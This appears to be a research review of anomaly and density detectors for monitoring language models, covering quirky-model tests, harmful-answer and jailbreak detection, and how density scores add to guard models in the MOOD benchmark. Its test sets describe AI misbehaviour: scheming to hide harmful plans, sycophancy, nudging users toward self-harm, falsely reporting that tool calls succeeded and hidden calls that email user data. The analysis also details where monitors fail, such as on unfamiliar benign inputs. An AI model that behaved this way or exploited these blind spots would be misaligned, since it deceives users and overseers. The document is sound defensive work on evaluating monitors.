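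In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) designed a test in which a model follows a faulty rule when answering if a certain name appears in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues made that test stricter. Chen and colleagues scored harmful answers from six models, and *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* scored attacks on models that read both images and text. The table shows what each detector had to separate.

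| Study | Fit set | Benign test examples | Target examples | What differs besides the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Easy questions, name Alice | Hard questions, name Alice | Hard questions, name Bob | Difficulty; the name |
| Johnston and colleagues | Easy questions, four Alice-like names | Hard questions, other Alice-like names | Hard questions, Bob-like names | Difficulty; new names; the type of name; in two tasks, the usual correct answer |
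| Chen and colleagues | 80% of about 206,000 safe answers from 12 sources | The other 20% | Harmful answers from three of the sources | Topic and format, since nine sources have only safe answers |
| *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* | 414 harmless prompts from one collection | The rest of that collection | Attacks from three other collections | The whole source, including topic and style of image |

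### Models that answer by a faulty rule

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, giving 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, the model judges whether a stated sum is true, and under Bob's rule a sum counts as true only if its first digit is one too high. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the answer under Bob's rule depends only on whether words such as "not" and "never" appear.

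The design imitates a model whose answers people can check on easy questions but not on hard ones. The fit set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, and the detector is tested on separating Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. For each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether Alice would call a statement true. They joined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and fitted a Gaussian to these vectors. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.95. Because these vectors have only one number per layer, their covariance is much easier to estimate than that of raw activations.

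However, every example used to fit the detectors contained the name Alice, and every anomaly contained Bob. A detector could therefore do well just by detecting the different name, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

### Varying the names

Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested the detectors on new, hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and the last twelve Bob-like names.

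They compared the old and new versions using a Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B. The extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks, so part of the detector's apparent success on the original version came from the name.

The stricter version may not remove this cue completely. The detector's training data excluded the test names, but the network was fine-tuned on all 32 names and learned which rule goes with each. Its activations may therefore contain a general "Bob-like" signal even when it doesn't apply the faulty rule. Mistral's results on modular addition fit this explanation, since the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.878 there even though the model failed to learn the faulty rule.

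Over all tasks, Mistral's Mahalanobis score also did slightly better on questions where both rules give the same answer (0.828) than on those where they differ (0.790). This is harder to interpret, because a detector should work even when a faulty rule happens to give the right answer, whether it responds to the model's internal reasoning or to the name. A useful control would be another copy of the model that makes a harmless change for Bob-like names, such as answering "correct" instead of "true". If the detector flagged those prompts just as often, it would be responding to any learned difference between the names, not to faulty reasoning in particular.

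The easy-to-hard design also makes AUROC an incomplete measure. Both halves of the test are harder than the fit set, so if difficulty raises all scores equally, the AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rises. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and that, compared with Alice's easy questions, her hard questions score 2 higher on average and Bob's hard questions score 4 higher. The AUROC between the hard groups is 0.92. A threshold that flags 1% of Alice's easy questions catches 95% of Bob's hard questions, but it also flags 37% of Alice's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. Both studies report AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold.

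### An average over very different tasks

In the stricter test, the Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Local outlier factor did slightly better on both, with 0.846 and 0.762. Johnston and colleagues say their datasets are small relative to the number of dimensions, which may have hurt the Mahalanobis distance because it requires estimating a full covariance matrix. They also tried a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance in preliminary experiments but dropped it because it performed poorly.

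Llama's results differ sharply between tasks, which the average does not show. The table gives Llama's Mahalanobis AUROC in three forms: the average of the single-layer results, the result from combining the scores of all layers, and the result at layer 10, which Johnston and colleagues list as the best layer.

| Task | Llama learned the faulty rule | Average layer | Layers combined | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
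| Addition | Yes | 0.925 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 0.907 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 0.936 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.867 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | Yes | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Sentiment of a text | Yes | 0.532 | 0.541 | 0.503 |
| Population of a city | Yes | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.621 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | No | 0.525 | 0.532 | 0.531 |
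| Hemisphere of a city | No | 0.513 | 0.517 | 0.616 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | No | 0.419 | 0.365 | 0.517 |
| Average | | 0.706 | 0.741 | 0.769 |

With the layers combined, the detector averages 0.993 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.489 on the other five. On three of the non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was no faulty behaviour to detect. Llama did learn the faulty rules for the other two, sentiment and population, but the detector did no better than chance on them.

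Johnston and colleagues ask whether anomalies are harder to detect in more capable models, since detectors did worse on Llama than on the less capable Mistral. Their averages are weak evidence of such a trend. They say they excluded SciQ and the hemisphere task for Llama because it had not learned the faulty rule, yet the average they report for Llama, 0.741, includes all ten tasks. Without those two, the average is 0.816, the same as Mistral's reported average. The two averages don't cover exactly the same tasks, so the match doesn't prove that the models are equally easy to monitor. But much of the apparent gap may come from tasks on which Llama had no faulty behaviour to detect.

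When the detector could use the unlabelled test data as well as the trusted data, the best average AUROC rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Both results came from a score based on the directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. Anomalies were common in the test data, so they could add a lot of variance. In real traffic with one anomaly in 10,000 inputs, they would hardly affect the variance, and the gain might disappear.

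### When the usual answer changes

Two tasks have a large benign shift that Johnston and colleagues did not intend. In SciQ, the correct answer is "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. In the population task, the answer is "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. A detector fitted on the easy questions may therefore flag a correct "false" as unusual.

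This could even push the AUROC below 0.5. If Bob's faulty rule gives "true" for some hard questions, those wrong answers would resemble the fit set more than Alice's correct ones do. On SciQ, the Mahalanobis distance had an average single-layer AUROC of 0.464 with Mistral, which fits this explanation. But the average was 0.867 on the population task, which has the same imbalance, so the shift doesn't always hide the anomaly. Johnston and colleagues kept both tasks to see how such shifts affect detectors. Anyone testing whether the faulty behaviour itself is detectable should first balance the answers within each level of difficulty.

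### Why the best-layer figures are optimistic

For the Mahalanobis distance, the "best" layer is 10 for Llama and 25 for Mistral on every task. Johnston and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen one layer for each detector across all tasks, which leaves less room for luck than choosing a layer for each task. The choice still relied on test results, which depend on labeled anomalies. Llama's average AUROC is 0.769 at layer 10, compared with 0.706 for an average layer. Layer 10 may really be better, but we can't tell from the data used to pick it how much of the difference would remain on a new task.

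The hemisphere task shows that such a figure can be misleading. The detector had an AUROC of 0.616 at layer 10 even though Llama had not learned the faulty rule, so this result reflects either chance or a response to the names.

A separate summary gives the best detector for each task, which adds another choice made after the results were known. For Mistral on sentiment, the best detector scores 0.760, while the average over detectors is 0.488. A builder facing a new kind of behaviour couldn't know in advance which detector would perform best. The 0.741 for Llama avoids this problem because it combines all the layers instead of picking one. To estimate the benefit of picking a layer, one could choose it on nine tasks, test it on the tenth, and repeat this with each task held out in turn.

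### Detectors that succeed on the same tasks

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors by plotting their AUROCs for each combination of task and layer. On activations, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts the sparse-autoencoder features active on the test input but never active on the trusted data.

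The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and a detector based on attribution was lower, at 0.60. Attribution estimates how much replacing each attention head's output would change the model's choice between "yes" and "no". On Mistral's sentence-implication task, local outlier factor had an average single-layer AUROC of 0.825 with attribution and 0.522 with activations. Attribution did worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely.

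Johnston and colleagues conclude that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions. The correlations between the detectors' AUROCs don't quite establish this, because each AUROC summarizes a whole task and layer. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 0.8 and miss different inputs. Llama's AUROCs also fall into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.5, so any two detectors that do well on arithmetic and badly elsewhere will be highly correlated. The correlations do show that when an activation-based detector fails on a task, switching to a different distance rarely fixes it.

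A measure of class separation helps to explain this pattern:

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / trace(S)

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and S is the covariance of both sets of activations together. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ the main exception. Computing the separation requires labelled anomalies, so it can be used to diagnose a failure on known behaviour but not to predict performance on unknown behaviour.

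### Harmful answers from six models

Chen and colleagues tested behaviour closer to what a safety monitor is meant to catch. Their safe set combines mathematics, code, general knowledge and ordinary instructions with safe answers from three safety benchmarks. The unsafe set contains about 314,000 examples per model from the same benchmarks: harmful requests (BeaverTails), hateful language (ToxiGen) and jailbreak attacks (HarmBench). Each model wrote a response, and they took the activation at the response's last token from a middle-to-late layer fixed in advance.

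Including safe answers from the same benchmarks as the harmful ones makes this a better test than one in which every harmful example comes from a separate source. The benign test examples still include many easy cases, such as school mathematics, which differs from hate speech in topic and format as well as safety. The fit uses enough data to be reliable, with about 165,000 examples, or about 40 per dimension for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

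Chen and colleagues compared the usual density scores with two scores computed on sparse-autoencoder features. The frequency-mask score, which their theorem covers, uses only the most frequently active features. The learned-mask score selects features separately for each cluster and measures how badly the autoencoder then reconstructs the activation. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by recall at a 5% false-positive rate, both averaged over the three unsafe categories.

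| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Frequency mask | Learned mask | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756, 26.4% | 0.780, 34.3% | 0.762, 28.7% | 0.794, 35.9% | 0.982, 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892, 45.8% | 0.881, 66.4% | 0.914, 67.5% | 0.896, 68.5% | 0.993, 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913, 40.9% | 0.906, 38.1% | 0.937, 45.7% | 0.912, 45.0% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914, 45.8% | 0.942, 63.9% | 0.915, 42.9% | 0.917, 58.1% | 0.993, 95.7% |
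| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.843, 42.1% | 0.925, 72.5% | 0.900, 53.5% | 0.919, 71.9% | 0.990, 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901, 64.1% | 0.861, 62.4% | 0.856, 26.4% | 0.904, 64.2% | 0.983, 94.2% |

Across the five larger models, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 0.893, close to the 0.904 and 0.909 of the sparse-autoencoder scores. The frequency mask and the Mahalanobis distance also have similar average recall, catching 47% and 48% of harmful answers, but the learned mask catches 62% and the Gaussian mixture 61%. The supervised probe catches 94%.

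Chen and colleagues report that their unsupervised scores trail the probe by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC on the larger models. Even the best unsupervised score on each of these models has recall 22 to 45 percentage points below the probe's. The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on labelled examples of all three unsafe categories. It would probably do worse on a kind of harm missing from its labels, as Fomin's probes did on left-out datasets.

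Harmful answers don't always have atypical activations. On Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, every unsupervised score has an AUROC below 0.80, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the quality of the model's representations. But the probe reaches 0.982 on the same model, so these answers are another case of what Balachandran calls "decodable but not detectable".

The results offer limited support for the claim that successful detectors must exploit local sparsity, meaning that similar inputs share a small set of active features. On the larger models, average AUROC is 0.790 with a frequency mask that chooses separate features for each cluster and 0.904 with a single mask for all the data. The frequency mask raises AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.090 on Gemma 4, but changes it by no more than 0.014 on the other four models.

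Chen and colleagues chose the settings for each model by AUROC and do not describe a separate selection set, so some of the differences between scores may come from tuning. Tuning probably helped the Mahalanobis distance little, because the smallest of the five candidate ridge values was best on all six models. The frequency mask had more settings to tune, namely the number of clusters and the number of features.

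### Did the covariance include unsafe examples?

The paper's two descriptions of the Mahalanobis covariance may not agree. The section on the data split says the covariance is estimated from the safe examples reserved for fitting. The description of the detector says the mean comes from safe examples and the covariance from "the full training pool". The paper doesn't specify whether that pool includes unsafe examples, but it might, because the supervised probe needed them for training.

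If the covariance did include them, the detector was not fitted on benign data alone, and its results may understate what a clean fit would achieve. Suppose a share p of the pool is unsafe, and unsafe activations have the same covariance as safe ones but a different mean. Let q be the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means under the safe covariance. Under the mixed covariance, it becomes

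q/(1 + p(1 − p)q),

which can never exceed 1/(p(1 − p)). With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the limit is 4. In 4,096 dimensions, where safe scores have a standard deviation of about 90, a shift with q = 400 would give an AUROC above 0.99 with a clean fit. With the mixed fit, q falls to about 4 and the AUROC to about 0.51.

The reported AUROCs of around 0.9 rule out such a collapse, but the pool could still have contained unsafe examples. Unsafe activations could score higher even when included in the fit, if they were more spread out than safe ones or if the pool contained few of them. The sparse-autoencoder scores lead by an average of 0.011 to 0.016 AUROC, which is small enough that a contaminated covariance could explain it. Any repeat of the comparison should fit every score to the same safe examples.

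### Simple scores on images and text

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows how an easy test can favour simple scores. It reuses JailDAM's original test. JailDAM is the autoencoder-based detector that confused harmless medical images with attacks. The fit set is 414 harmless prompts from MM-Vet v2, a collection of questions about images. The test set combines the remaining fifth of the collection, about 100 prompts, with attacks from three other collections.

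A Mahalanobis distance fitted only to the benign prompts had an AUROC of 0.994 on activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, a model that reads images and text. The average distance to the three nearest neighbours scored 0.964. Both beat JailDAM (0.955) and more elaborate systems such as GradSafe (0.851) and HiddenDetect (0.805).

The Mahalanobis result is suspiciously good for a detector fitted on only 414 examples in 4,096 dimensions, where the score depends heavily on the regularisation. The distance also reached 0.977 on embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model for general image and text tasks. FLAVA is not the model under attack, so its embeddings don't show whether an attack works on LLaVA. Most likely, the scores are high because MM-Vet prompts and the attacks differ in many ordinary ways. A plot of the main directions of variation supports this, since the benign and malicious groups form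 clearly separate clusters.

When the study added harmless inputs from new sources, such as the medical images, JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, fell from 94.9% to 56.9%, while recall hardly changed (97.6% and 94.5%). For every 100 attacks it caught, the detector raised about 5 false alarms in the original test and about 76 in the new one. These false-alarm counts depend on how many harmless inputs the test contains. The results are for JailDAM's autoencoder, so they don't show how much worse the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores would perform, but both scores also treat distance from the benign data as suspicious and so have the same weakness in principle.

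### Tests with unfamiliar safe inputs

Chen and colleagues measured this weakness in their frequency-mask score. They set a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, then applied it to about 54,000 harmless examples from two new sources. One was HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, and the other was a set of conversations in which people ask for help.

| Model | New harmless examples flagged | Harmful examples flagged |
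|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 0.4% |

On five of the six models, the detector flagged a larger share of the new harmless examples than of the harmful ones. Recall was also far lower than in the main comparison. One possible reason is that this test pools all the harmful examples, so the largest collection dominates, whereas the main comparison gives the three categories equal weight.

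They largely repaired the detector by rescaling its scores within each cluster of the safe data, using a labelled sample of 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. The frequency mask then flagged at most 4.1% of the remaining new harmless examples, and its AUROC against all the benign data rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. This worked because the two kinds of atypical input gather in different clusters. On each model, two to nine clusters contained half of the harmful examples, one to three contained half of the new harmless ones, and no cluster belonged to both groups.

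One per cent is still roughly 3,000 harmful and 500 harmless examples. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two sources as the test, so those sources were no longer unfamiliar to the detector. The result shows that builders can correct false alarms on a new source once they have identified it, much as Feng and colleagues did for Swahili. Testing on a third source, used in neither the fit nor the correction, would show whether the detector now handles new harmless inputs in general.

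Detectors that use labelled attacks still need to be tested on benign data from new sources. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares each input's distance from benign data with its distance from known attacks. In its harder benchmark, all the benign test collections differ from those used for training. At LLaVA's layer 16, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.986 but flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs at a threshold chosen on held-out training data. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false positive rate was about 25%, with similar AUROCs. The scores still ranked most attacks above most harmless inputs, but the threshold was too low for the new sources.

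As in the leave-one-source-out check, a test of benign shift should report a separate false-positive rate for each new source, at a threshold fixed on familiar data. A pooled AUROC hides poor performance on a new source because it averages the AUROCs for all sources, weighted by the number of benign examples from each. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 against familiar inputs and 0.50 against unfamiliar ones, the pooled figure is 0.905 when a tenth of the benign test examples are unfamiliar and 0.725 when half are. With 500 independent examples per source, a measured false-positive rate of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect failures as large as those in the table.

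The choice of new sources matters as much as their number. Medical images and a new language test large changes, while harder questions from a familiar task test a smaller one. Changing one property at a time, such as length, format or topic, shows which kind of change raises the scores. Closely matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts help check whether the detector responds to harm at all. The vision-language study chose layers using SGXSTest, whose harmless and malicious prompts come in nearly identical pairs, so topic and style can't explain much of the separation. Similar pairs that weren't used to choose layers would make a strict final test. If the harmful prompts score no higher than their harmless counterparts, a high AUROC on other data probably comes from differences in topic or source.

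## Adding a density score to an existing monitor

In Chen and colleagues' tests, density scores caught far fewer harmful answers than a supervised probe. A weak detector can still be worth running beside a stronger one if it catches inputs that the stronger one misses. An operator who already has a guard model therefore needs to know how much recall the density score adds for the same number of false alarms.

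### Spending the same alarm budget

Suppose a guard model catches 60% of harmful conversations at an FPR of 1%. The operator adds a density detector, also set to an FPR of 1%, and flags every conversation that either detector flags. Recall rises to 66%, but the FPR also rises to 2% if the two detectors raise their false alarms on different conversations. If loosening the guard's own threshold to an FPR of 2% would raise its recall to 65%, the density score adds only one point of recall at the same FPR.

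The table shows the same example for a day with a million harmless conversations and 1,000 harmful ones.

| Monitor | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at 1% FPR | 10,000 | 600 |
| Either detector, each at 1% | 20,000 | 660 |
| Guard at 2% FPR | 20,000 | 650 |

The operator has to measure the combined FPR, because it depends on how many false alarms the guard and the density score share. Here it could be from 1% to 2%. An operator who can handle at most 10,000 false alarms would tighten both thresholds until the combination flags 1% of harmless conversations, then compare its recall with the guard's 60%.

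Loosening a guard's threshold can raise its recall a lot. With a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, Feng and colleagues measured an average recall of 33.7% at an FPR of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. Each doubling of the FPR raised recall by about five points, so if adding a density score raises recall by five points but also doubles the FPR, it does no better than loosening the guard's own threshold.

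### How Feng and colleagues combined the scores

Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is the most direct test of whether a density score helps a guard model. Commercial guards are trained on so many known failures that it is hard to find one outside their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to AI assistants. A language model wrote responses with a specified degree of harmful intent, and a second model rated how harmful each response was. These ratings determined the safe and unsafe labels.

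They fine-tuned guards from six pretrained models, three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. For the density score, they fitted one Gaussian to the guard's last-layer activations on the safe training conversations. They had also trained the guard on these conversations, but they set the threshold on separate ones. They computed the perplexity score with another copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned on the safe conversations.

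The combined score is a weighted sum:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

A sum can flag a conversation that is moderately suspicious on both scores, which the either-detector rule would miss. The weight λ also has to correct for scale, since Mahalanobis distances were typically between 50 and 100 and the guard's outputs were much smaller. Feng and colleagues combined perplexity and Mahalanobis distance by normalising the two scores and averaging them to get S_OOD. They set one threshold on the combined score, at an FPR of 1% on the safe in-distribution conversations. This keeps the false-positive rate equal for every monitor they compared, at least on that kind of traffic.

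They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the kind the guard had trained on. They used no OOD examples to make this choice, which is the main strength of the design. But they measured that recall on the in-distribution test set, so the combination could not do worse than the guard there, and they included that set among the eight in their reported averages. Choosing a single number on 784 conversations leaves little room for overfitting, but the other seven sets are a cleaner test.

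### Where the gains were

The table gives recall at 1% FPR for the guard based on Gemma 2 9B. In the scheming set, the assistant tries to hide a harmful plan that its written reasoning reveals. In the controlling set, it nudges users towards acts that harm them. In the missing-tools set, it pretends that a failed or unavailable software call succeeded. In the hidden-calls set, it makes calls that it doesn't disclose, such as emailing a user's data to someone else.

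| Test set | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Gain with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 0.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 23.7 |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 10.0 |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 7.0 |
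| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.1 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | −0.6 |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 6.9 |

Adding both scores raised average recall by about seven percentage points and improved every set except hidden tool calls. On the seven OOD sets, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Four sets account for almost all of the gain, and jailbreaks alone account for more than 40% of it. The improvement on missing tools is one or two conversations out of 1,458.

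Adding Mahalanobis distance alone to the guard raised recall on hidden tool calls to 8.5%, but adding perplexity as well lowered it to 2.2%, below the guard's recall on its own. An operator most concerned about tool deception should therefore leave perplexity out, even though including it gives the best average.

### Large ratios from a small base

Relative gains in recall are misleading on the three hardest sets, where they are largest. Adding Mahalanobis distance tripled recall on hidden tool calls and multiplied it by 4.5 on missing tools. On insecure code, recall rose from zero to 1.8%, an infinite relative gain, but the combined monitor still missed more than 98% of the conversations. It caught about 36 of 1,998, while flagging conversations at random at the same 1% FPR would catch about 20.

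Using ratios also affects Feng and colleagues' explanation of when the density score helps. They plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5-32B guard along their main directions of variation and found that in-distribution conversations lie mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. The three tool-deception and insecure-code sets lie furthest from the line and had the largest relative gains from Mahalanobis distance. But they gained only between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points, compared with 22.2 for jailbreaks and 18.6 for scheming. So being far from the line did not mean that the detector caught many of a set's conversations.

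A more useful ratio is the share of the guard's misses that the addition recovers, (r₁ − r₀)/(1 − r₀), where r₀ and r₁ are recall before and after. With both scores on Gemma 2 9B, this share is 44% for jailbreaks, 40% for controlling answers, 23% for scheming and 20% for sycophancy, but only 0.6% for insecure code. The ratio isn't inflated when r₀ is near zero, and it also reflects gains on sets such as controlling answers, where the guard already caught most of the conversations.

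### The gain on other guards

| Base model | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 32.1% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 35.4% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 41.4% | 43.6% | 43.5% |

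Adding Mahalanobis distance improved all six guards, by an average of 5.1 points. Adding both scores gained 5.7 points on average but only 0.4 on Gemma 2 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that this guard was poorly trained, because they used the same training settings for every size. Their rule for choosing λ may also have contributed. With both scores, recall on every test set stayed within about two points of the recall of the guard alone, as one would expect if perplexity had forced λ close to zero.

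The paper claims that a small guard with OOD detection matches or beats a guard 20 times larger. The 1.5B Qwen model with both scores reaches 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32B guard alone. The small model's advantage depends on the scheming set, where its guard caught 35.8% before any score was added and the large guard caught 24.8%. Without that set, the large guard leads by 1.9 points. The comparison is stronger evidence that guards vary unpredictably on unfamiliar failures than that a density score can substitute for a larger guard.

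### When the harmless traffic is unfamiliar too

All of these comparisons count false alarms only on safe conversations like those in training. The monitors' false-alarm rates are no longer equal on other harmless conversations. In Feng and colleagues' Swahili test, the combined monitor flagged nearly every harmless conversation and the guard alone flagged none. These results can be used to estimate how many extra false alarms the combined monitor would raise.

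Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is in Swahili. The combined monitor's FPR rises from 1% to about 2%, while the guard's stays near 1%. The guard could then use a threshold with a 2% FPR and raise the same number of false alarms, provided that it still flagged few Swahili conversations. At that threshold its recall was 44.1%, against 44.8% for the combination, so the gain from adding the density score shrinks from six points to less than one. Refitting with a few Swahili conversations reverses most of this loss, but someone has to notice the new language first.

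The seven failure sets also have no harmless counterparts. Many of the jailbreaks use ciphers or role-play, and a harmless riddle in the same cipher might score just as high. The 23.7-point gain on jailbreaks shows that the combination flags such conversations, but not how much of the signal comes from the harm and how much from the cipher.

### Testing a difference between two monitors

A gain of a few points can also be chance. The usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A, with m OOD and n benign examples, is

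SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)]/(mn).

An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 500 examples of each kind has a standard error of about 0.010. If a researcher tested two detectors on separate samples of this size, the difference between their AUROCs would have a standard error of 0.014, so a gain would need to reach about 0.028 to be distinguishable from zero.

In practice both detectors score the same examples, so an unusually hard set of examples lowers both results. If r is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is 0.010 × √(2(1 − r)). A gain of 0.013 is enough when r = 0.8, and 0.006 is enough when r = 0.95. A guard and the same guard plus a density score will usually be highly correlated because they share most of their score, so treating them as independent would mean missing real gains. Two density scores can also be highly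 correlated, as Johnston and colleagues' correlations between detectors suggest.

DeLong's test takes account of the pairing without assuming a value of r. For each OOD example, it computes the share of benign examples that the example outscores under the first detector, and the same share under the second, and takes the difference. It does the equivalent for each benign example. The variance of the difference in AUROC is then

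var(OOD differences)/m + var(benign differences)/n.

At a fixed threshold, the difference in recall between two monitors depends only on the harmful examples on which they disagree. Suppose that among 500 harmful conversations, the new monitor catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one caught. Recall rises by four percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. If recalls of 60% and 64% were compared as though they came from different conversations, the margin would be six points, too wide to distinguish the gain from noise.

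Both calculations assume independent examples and ignore uncertainty in the threshold. A bootstrap can address both problems. The researcher draws whole groups, such as all conversations from one template, with replacement until the new sample has as many groups as the original, and uses the same draw for both monitors. The researcher then resets each monitor's threshold on the redrawn benign calibration groups and measures the difference in recall on the redrawn harmful groups. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

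Resetting the threshold matters at low FPRs. If, by chance, the guard in MOOD had a true FPR of 0.8% and the combined monitor had one of 1.2%, the difference in thresholds alone would give the combined monitor about three more points of recall, judging by how the guard's recall rises with its FPR. Since both thresholds are set on the same conversations, their errors should partly cancel, but a paired bootstrap is needed to measure how much.

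### Datasets vary more than examples

An interval based on examples tells the operator what would happen with more conversations of the same seven kinds. A density score is supposed to help with the next kind of failure, which nobody has collected. For K test sets with n examples each, the variance of the average gain is roughly

σ_sets²/K + σ_examples²/(Kn),

where σ_sets is how much the true gain varies from one kind of failure to another. More examples per set reduce only the second term.

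In MOOD, the first term is much larger. With both scores on Gemma 2 9B, the gains on the seven OOD sets range from −0.6 to 23.7 points and average 7.9. Their spread gives the average a standard error of 3.4 points, while sampling of examples contributes at most about 0.6. A conventional 95% interval for the average gain runs from −0.4 to 16.2 points. This interval is rough, because it rests on only seven skewed values and Feng and colleagues did not draw the failures at random from all possible failures. But it reflects the uncertainty better than the number of test conversations, which exceeds 10,000. An operator would learn more from testing ten more kinds of failure, with 200 conversations each, than from doubling the size of the existing sets.

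The six base models show some of the variation between trained guards, but they don't solve this problem because all of them face the same seven failures.

### Variation between training runs

Retraining the same guard with a different random seed can also change the result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for supervised probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They did not test a density score, but the same comparison would also work for one.

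They trained each probe design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error and measured its error on the test data. To check whether the better of two designs would win again, they resampled the seeds many times, repeated the selection and counted the wins. Their chosen design computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It beat two linear probes in every resample and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6%. It won 51% of the time against a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated program search, so the two are indistinguishable.

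The 99.6% applies to a repeat with new seeds on the same test prompts, not to new kinds of attack. For the language models they prompted to classify requests, Kramár and colleagues calculated error bars from the number of test prompts, since those models had no seeds to vary. They point out that the two kinds of interval measure different kinds of uncertainty, although both appear in one chart.

Fitting a Mahalanobis distance involves no randomness, but the guard that produces the activations depends on its training seed. Anyone repeating MOOD could train several guards with different seeds, refit the distance to each one's activations, and compare each guard alone with the same guard plus the distance. That would show whether the gain holds across training runs.

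Kramár and colleagues compare monitors by a weighted average of error rates instead of at a fixed FPR. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. With a weight on missed attacks one-fifth as large, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks eighth instead of first, and one of the probes ranks first instead of seventh. The researchers started with this lower weight but raised it because it led to very high miss rates. An operator who prefers a weighted error to a fixed FPR should settle the weights before comparing monitors.

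### What a claimed gain has to beat

A significant gain shows that the density score contains information the guard lacks, but a simpler score might contain the same information. Each control should therefore be combined with the guard using the same rule, with its own λ, and evaluated at the same FPR.

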